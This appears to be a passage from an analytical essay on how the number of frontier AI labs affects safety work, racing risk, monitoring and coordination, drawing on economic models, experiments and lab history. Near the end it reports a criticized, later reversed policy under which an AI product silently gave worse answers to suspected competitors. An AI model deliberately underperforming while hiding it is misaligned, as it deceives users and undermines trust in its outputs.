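In the earlier example of safety work that comes in degrees, the five labs together produce 16F² units, where F is the largest lab's share of the benefit. An entrant that cuts that share from 0.4 to 0.3 lowers the group's safety work from 2.56 units to 1.44, because the largest lab now has less to lose.

Suppose instead that the entrant finds its own customers and takes none of the leader's. The five existing labs together valued T units of safety work at 40√T, of which the leader's benefit was 16√T. If the entrant adds a benefit of 4√T, the total becomes 44√T and the leader's share falls to 36 per cent. The leader's own benefit is still 16√T, so it still buys 2.56 units. The best amount for the group rises from 16 units to 19.4 because one more lab now benefits, so the group does as much safety work as before but falls further short of the best amount.

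Olson claimed that a larger group falls further short of the optimal amount of a collective good, and also that it provides less in total. The example separates these claims, and economists soon disputed the second. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, and McGuire (1974), in *Group Size, Group Homogeneity, and the Aggregate Provision of a Pure Public Good*, argued that a larger group will normally provide more of a good when one member's enjoyment of it takes nothing from another's. Their argument depends on the income effects described earlier. Suppose, as in the example, that each lab would spend a tenth of its resources on safety if it were alone, and that every lab now has 100.

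| Number of identical labs | Safety work by each | Total | Best total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 3 | 3.6 | 10.7 | 30 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 10.9 | 50 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11.0 | 100 |

Each lab does less as others enter, but it puts a little of what it saves back into safety, so the total rises slowly towards 11.1. The shortfall grows, as Olson said it would, but his claim that the total shrinks is wrong on these assumptions.

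Esteban and Ray (2001) gave another reason for doubt, based on costs. If each extra unit of safety work costs a lab more than the last, perhaps because good researchers are hard to find, spreading the work over more labs makes it cheaper. Suppose a lab's cost rises with the square of the work it does, each unit of work is worth a fixed sum to the industry, and the labs split this sum equally. Doubling the number of labs then halves each lab's work and leaves the total unchanged. If the newcomers do not reduce any lab's benefit, the total doubles.

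The labs fit neither case neatly. All of them benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, and one lab's benefit doesn't reduce another's. But what each would lose in a catastrophe is mostly its business, and an entrant may take some of that. This would only modestly weaken a lab's incentive to prevent a catastrophe. If a newcomer took a quarter of the value of a lab worth $1.5 trillion, a research programme costing $1.5 billion would have to cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.13 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 0.1. A delay that costs a tenth of the lab's value would still need to cut it by 10 points, because the cost of the delay falls in proportion to that value. If entry weakens restraint, the main reason is probably not that the leader has less to lose.

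### Watching more labs

When five labs share a cost of 30 equally and one stops paying, each of the others has to pay 25 per cent more to cover it. With ten labs the increase is about 11 per cent, and with twenty it is about 5 per cent. Olson thought that once a group is large enough, its members stop noticing such an increase, or at least stop reacting to it.

AI labs would monitor one another's models more than one another's payments, and a handful of companies can do that fairly easily. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which models deals between labs to combine their assets, treats a small number of labs as an enforcement mechanism, since each can identify possible partners and see violations. But each deal still has to be set up and verified, and if labs deal in pairs, that work grows quickly as new labs enter. Three labs make 3 pairs, five make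 10 and ten make 45. An evaluator that works inside every lab, as METR already does inside two, would avoid most of this growth.

Trust also gets harder to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a leader with one rival should slow down if it thinks the chance that the rival will join in is better than about one in six. If any one of several rivals could spoil the arrangement by racing, and the other numbers stayed the same, the leader would need to think each rival was more likely to join in. The chance would have to be at least 64 per cent for each of four rivals, or 82 per cent for each of nine.

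False alarms also become more common. If each lab has an independent 5 per cent chance in any year of doing something innocent that looks like cheating, such as buying a large block of computing power for its customers, the chance that at least one lab does so is 14 per cent with three labs, 23 per cent with five and 40 per cent with ten. If the labs have agreed to resume the race at the first sign of cheating, a larger group will on average resume it sooner, even though nobody has cheated. They could forgive the first apparent offence, but then a lab could cheat once without being punished.

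### More places where an accident can start

In the earlier example, each of five labs had an independent 2 per cent chance of ruining them all. A lab that paused would lose 5 per cent of its value, so at least three had to pause together for any of them to gain. If five more labs enter with the same 2 per cent risk each, the total risk rises from just under 10 per cent to about 18 per cent. Three labs are still enough to make a joint pause worthwhile for each of them, because each lab that pauses removes its own 2 per cent risk however many others there are.

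The result changes if more labs share the same total danger. Each of ten labs then contributes about 1 per cent, and six have to pause before any of them gains. An entrant that brings new danger therefore makes everyone less safe, but a small coalition can still be worthwhile. An entrant that only divides the existing danger leaves safety unchanged but makes restraint harder to organise. Both calculations hold the cost of a pause fixed, though it would probably rise with the number of labs outside the coalition, because they could take customers from the labs that paused.

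More labs also mean more judgements about whether a model is safe. Suppose several labs build similar dangerous models, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that its own is safe to release. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 27 per cent with three labs and 65 per cent with ten. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic member of the group decides for everyone. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses it as a problem for the AI industry, which is young and, according to the paper, has many optimistic founders. For goods that depend on the weakest contribution, such as protection of similar models against theft, a new lab can only lower the level of protection or leave it unchanged.

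### How the number of labs changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the oldest formal model of an AI race, which includes the number of competitors. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first transformative AI. A disaster then occurs with probability 1 minus the winner's safety level. Enmity, e, measures how bad it is to lose to a rival, where 1 means as bad as the disaster.

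If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can afford to spend its lead on safety and no more. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the result. With a lead of Δ, the winner chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. When μ is no larger than e, the average risk of disaster with n teams is

1 − μ / (e(n + 1)).

The number of teams matters because the average gap between the best team and the second best is μ/(n + 1). When more teams draw capabilities from the same range, the top two are likely to be closer, which leaves the winner less room for caution. The table uses this formula and its counterpart for larger values of μ, with e set to 1.

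| Teams | Risk when μ = 1 | Risk when μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 23% |
| 3 | 75% | 32% |
| 4 | 80% | 39% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |

A higher μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. Entry adds fewer percentage points to the risk when μ is low, mainly because the risk is already so high. The levels of risk should not be taken literally, since the model describes an extreme case in which one team wins everything and losing is as bad as a disaster. It is more credible that entry raises the risk by narrowing the gap between the leading teams, though an entrant that stays far behind does not have this effect. The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* also says that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another, which is in tension with the argument that labs should reveal their progress. But in this model teams use the information only to decide how many corners to cut,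 because they move once and cannot punish one another.

Bova and colleagues use the model to study a windfall clause, a pledge to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge makes losing less bad and so reduces the effective enmity. If five teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 pledged half the prize to causes they valued as highly as their own profits, the risk would fall from 83 to 67 per cent. To get firms to join, they suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor has signed. Entry is then a serious problem, because a single newcomer that refuses to sign releases all the others.

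A more recent model, from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), allows the danger to be so great that no firm would want the race at all. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but slows the firm down. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so artificial general intelligence arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

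They also find that above a critical number of firms, the arrival of such a system has a negative expected value for each firm, yet the firms race anyway. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the winner's prize is worth 100, a disaster costs every firm 100, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. With N equal firms, the arrival of the system is worth 80/N − 20 to each, which is 6.7 with three firms, zero with four and −4 with five. A firm that drops out while its rivals carry on expects −20, so all five stay in. Tan's two-player race has the same logic, but in this example the number of competitors determines whether it applies. In the full model, the danger also rises with the number of firms.

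Extra resources for every firm always speed up the race, but they switch from making the resulting system safer to making it more dangerous once the number of firms passes the same cutoff. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that when there are few firms, extra resources can make the race safer because each firm has room for both safety and speed. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the two, suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. A restriction on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few. The theory does not establish whether the number of labs today is above or below the cutoff.

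Gan calculates that the more labs there are, the larger the cut in hazard a racing lab requires before it accepts another month of delay. The table gives his results, except for the required cut for five labs and the last column, which are calculated here from his formulas.

| Labs | Cut in hazard needed per month | Computing power on research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe | Cut needed if each lab adds its own hazard |
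|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 | 53% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 8.0% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 | 81% | 7.5% |

In the main version, the industry's total hazard at a given pace is the same however many labs there are. Each new lab therefore leaves every lab responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and with one more rival to take the prize from, which strengthens both reasons to race. The fourth lab raises research to 95 per cent, the most that the model allows, so a fifth has no effect. Much of the jump from 11 to 95 per cent comes from the shape of the curve that relates research to hazard, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

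The last column covers the case where each new lab brings as much hazard as each of the original three. A lab is then responsible for the same amount of danger however many others enter. Its chance of winning the prize shrinks as they do, so beyond three labs a month's head start is worth less to it. The required cut therefore peaks at three labs, and each lab may race a little less hard after that. Total danger still rises with every added lab in the cases Gan calculates, from one lab to five, because a catastrophe could begin in more places. He presents this as a numerical finding that need not hold for other values.

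Gan gives every new lab its own computing power, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed amount among all labs. Real entry is probably a mixture, because a new lab raises money that would not otherwise have gone into AI but also bids for the same chips and researchers as existing labs.

### Why open publication could slow the race

In the main version of Gan's model, the number of labs does not affect the pace under a common rule. It also has no effect if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, because no lab can then get ahead and all of them slow to the pace of the common rule. With N labs, one lab's extra research moves both the shared finishing date and the shared hazard by one Nth as much as if every lab had done it. Each lab therefore weighs delay as the whole industry does, whether there are three labs or thirty. Ending the contest alone would slow the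 labs less, because each would still count only its own share of the hazard.

The result holds only if every lab publishes. An entrant that reads the others' findings and keeps its own secret is back in the contest with an advantage. Delaying publication has a similar effect. On Gan's figure for the sensitivity of the contest, holding a finding back for three months would multiply a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.25 if the finding gave it a three-month head start.

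Gan treats the catastrophe as a loss of control over a misaligned system, which leaves out deliberate misuse. Open findings, and especially open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give people outside the race access to capable systems. The added risk of misuse might outweigh the benefit of slowing the labs, and the model does not compare the two.

### Experiments with different numbers of players

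The best-known laboratory evidence on small numbers comes from markets. In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004), groups of two to five sellers repeatedly chose how much to produce, and the price fell as their total output rose. In a standard market of this kind, sellers who act as one hold output to half the fully competitive level. If each seller maximises its own profit given what the others produce, output is 67 per cent of that level with two sellers, 75 with three, 80 with four and 83 with five. In the experiment, pairs managed some collusion, while groups of three produced about as much as sellers acting separately would. Groups of four and five never colluded, and some of them came close to full competition.

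Olson's own example of an exclusive good is holding back output, so this is the closest experimental equivalent to AI labs holding back products. The frontier has roughly as many labs as there were sellers in the groups where collusion disappeared. But the sellers were identical, could not talk to each other, and risked nothing worse than a low profit. AI labs can talk, within the limits of antitrust law, and a shared danger gives them a reason to hold back that the sellers lacked.

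*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac et al., 1994) tested contributions to an inclusive good in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. Players divided tokens between a private account and a group account, and each token in the group account paid every member a fixed fraction of its value, however large the group. A purely selfish player would therefore have contributed nothing. When the fraction was 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. When it was 0.75, group size made no clear difference.

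The experiment's design explains much of this. Each token contributed returned 0.30 tokens to every member, so it was worth 1.2 tokens in total to a group of four and 30 to a group of a hundred, while the giver's own return stayed the same. Adding members therefore made cooperation more valuable without taking anything from existing members. This corresponds to the case where a new lab leaves the leading lab's stake intact. The result supports Chamberlin and McGuire against Olson in that case, but it has little bearing on a new lab that takes customers from existing ones.

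Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran races with more than two competitors, but the players were language models. In each round, every player chose safe development, which moved it forward by 1, or unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player in front won a prize of 100 but could lose everything, and this risk rose with the share of rounds in which it had chosen unsafe development. The three-, four- and five-player games made up 180 races and 6,120 decisions.

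| Model | Unsafe choices, 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither small OpenAI model became steadily less safe as players were added, and the difference between the two models was far larger than any difference between group sizes. Instructions had an even larger effect. GPT-5.4-nano's share of unsafe choices differed by 98 percentage points depending on whether it was told it was the most cautious or the most daring kind of executive.

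Pham and colleagues rightly do not attribute the table's results to group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs. By their formula, a round in which everyone is safe gives each player 0.33 with three players, 0 with four and −0.20 with five. The payoff from playing safe therefore fell as the group grew, although the gain from switching to unsafe play also shrank slightly. The study had no matching two-player races. When the researchers quizzed a different small model on the rules, it recalled them almost perfectly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Moreover, an unsafe winner in the game ruins only itself, so even an unconfounded result would concern private risk-taking, while the dispute over AI labs is mostly about a danger that falls on all of them.

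### The labs that have entered

People have often started new frontier labs in reaction to existing ones, and several founders cited safety as their reason. OpenAI began in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind, partly because its founders did not want one company to control the technology. People who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021 and Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Elon Musk, also an OpenAI founder, started xAI in 2023. Worry about a leading lab's behavior can thus add a competitor, which is odd under a theory in which members contribute less when others neglect the shared good. Some entrants have also stopped competing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training its own large models.

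Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and notes that universities cannot get the computing power to take part. Following close behind the frontier is cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed close to OpenAI's best publicly available system on many reasoning tests. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by about three months on average, and in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. These averages depend on the tests used and predate most 2026 models, so the gap may now be larger or smaller.

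Even a seven-month gap weakens the arguments about a lone leader. A leader that paused for a year would be overtaken before it resumed if its follower kept going, and Anthropic's promise to pause alone lapses when a competitor is about to catch up. The gap does less damage to conditional pacing. On the ten-year scale used for Fudenberg and Koh's example, it is a lead of about 0.06, far below the 0.29 at which their leader would rather race than wait. The leader could let the follower catch up, provided the follower then slowed down too.

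Companies have sometimes changed their conduct because of a newcomer. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the *New York Times* reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept in releasing AI products and to shorten its reviews. Google was the incumbent and OpenAI was new to the consumer market, so this is close to what the race models predict. However, the evidence is a newspaper's account of internal plans, and the risks Google had in mind were embarrassing or harmful answers more than catastrophes.

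The most direct statement from a lab came after DeepSeek released R1. Sam Altman called the model impressive, welcomed the new competitor and wrote, "we will pull up some releases". It is hard to tell how much R1 changed OpenAI's plans. OpenAI released o3-mini four days after Altman's statement, but he had already said in December that it would come out around the end of January. A company under pressure from investors also has reason to sound as if it is speeding up.

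Amodei drew a different conclusion from the same event. He wrote that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models that were seven to ten months older, and he argued for stricter controls on exports of advanced chips to China. A leading lab can respond to new entrants by trying to keep them out as well as by developing models faster. Konwinski describes a more direct attempt to keep competitors out. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic was criticized for a policy that allowed its product to silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems, and it reversed the policy.

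### Whether fewer labs would be safer

The race models seem to imply that a smaller industry would be safer. In Gan's formula, a single lab has no rival to beat and bears all the hazard it creates, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 per cent. But it would still ignore potential losses to everyone outside the company.

Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, objects that concentration is a danger in itself. He accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons, but thinks the safety debate has drifted from that worry to letting a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and on what. Good intentions, he writes, "are not a governance system". He also argues on safety grounds that medicine and aviation improved because many people could challenge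 assumptions and find mistakes, and that a few secretive labs exclude most of the people who could do the same for AI. He wants a publicly supported research commons with frontier-scale computing power, although he concedes its budget would not match those of the largest labs.

Konwinski and the race theorists disagree less than they seem to. In the race models, the danger comes from competitors for a prize, while Konwinski mostly wants more people to examine the technology. A commons that did not sell a rival product would add reviewers without adding much to the competition, though it would need strong security if it held frontier models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the entry of a cautious public project that prioritizes safety can improve matters. According to UChicago Harris, such a project would also lead private competitors to behave more carefully. Their model leaves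 out abuse of power by the winner, which is the harm Konwinski wants taken into account.

Merging the labs might also achieve less than the models imply. *Should there be just one western AGI project* accepts that a single project would reduce racing among Western developers, but perhaps not by much, since the alternative might be several well-regulated projects that compete partly on safety. The race with China would remain, and its intensity would depend mainly on the size of the American lead. A larger lead would give the United States less reason to hurry.

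Another proposal does not limit the number of companies but tries to keep followers out of the most dangerous work. *The IAEA Solution*, by Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, models this on the nuclear non-proliferation regime, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with civilian nuclear power. The laggard agrees not to develop one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares discoveries of other kinds. This can work where cash payments would not, because a leader has little reason to keep paying once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume racing if the leader breaks the agreement, which gives the leader a reason to keep it. The agreement does not require perfect monitoring by either side.

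When the rewards of being first are high, though, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. A laggard too far behind cannot make a credible threat, and one very close behind presumably has too good a chance of winning to give up the race. The shifting order of today's leading labs suggests that many of them are too close to one another for such a deal.

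Stafford and Trager analyse one leader and one laggard, with competition between great powers in mind. Several laggards would complicate matters, because a leader that shared its discoveries with one of them would reduce the danger for the other labs too, and every leading lab would prefer that another did the sharing. Deterring entry would then be a collective good that the leading labs have to provide. Generous terms could encourage people to start companies in order to be bought off. A lab that shared technology with a rival in return for its staying out of a market would also face the antitrust problem that a joint pause raises, probably in a worse form, because the two would be agreeing not to compete.
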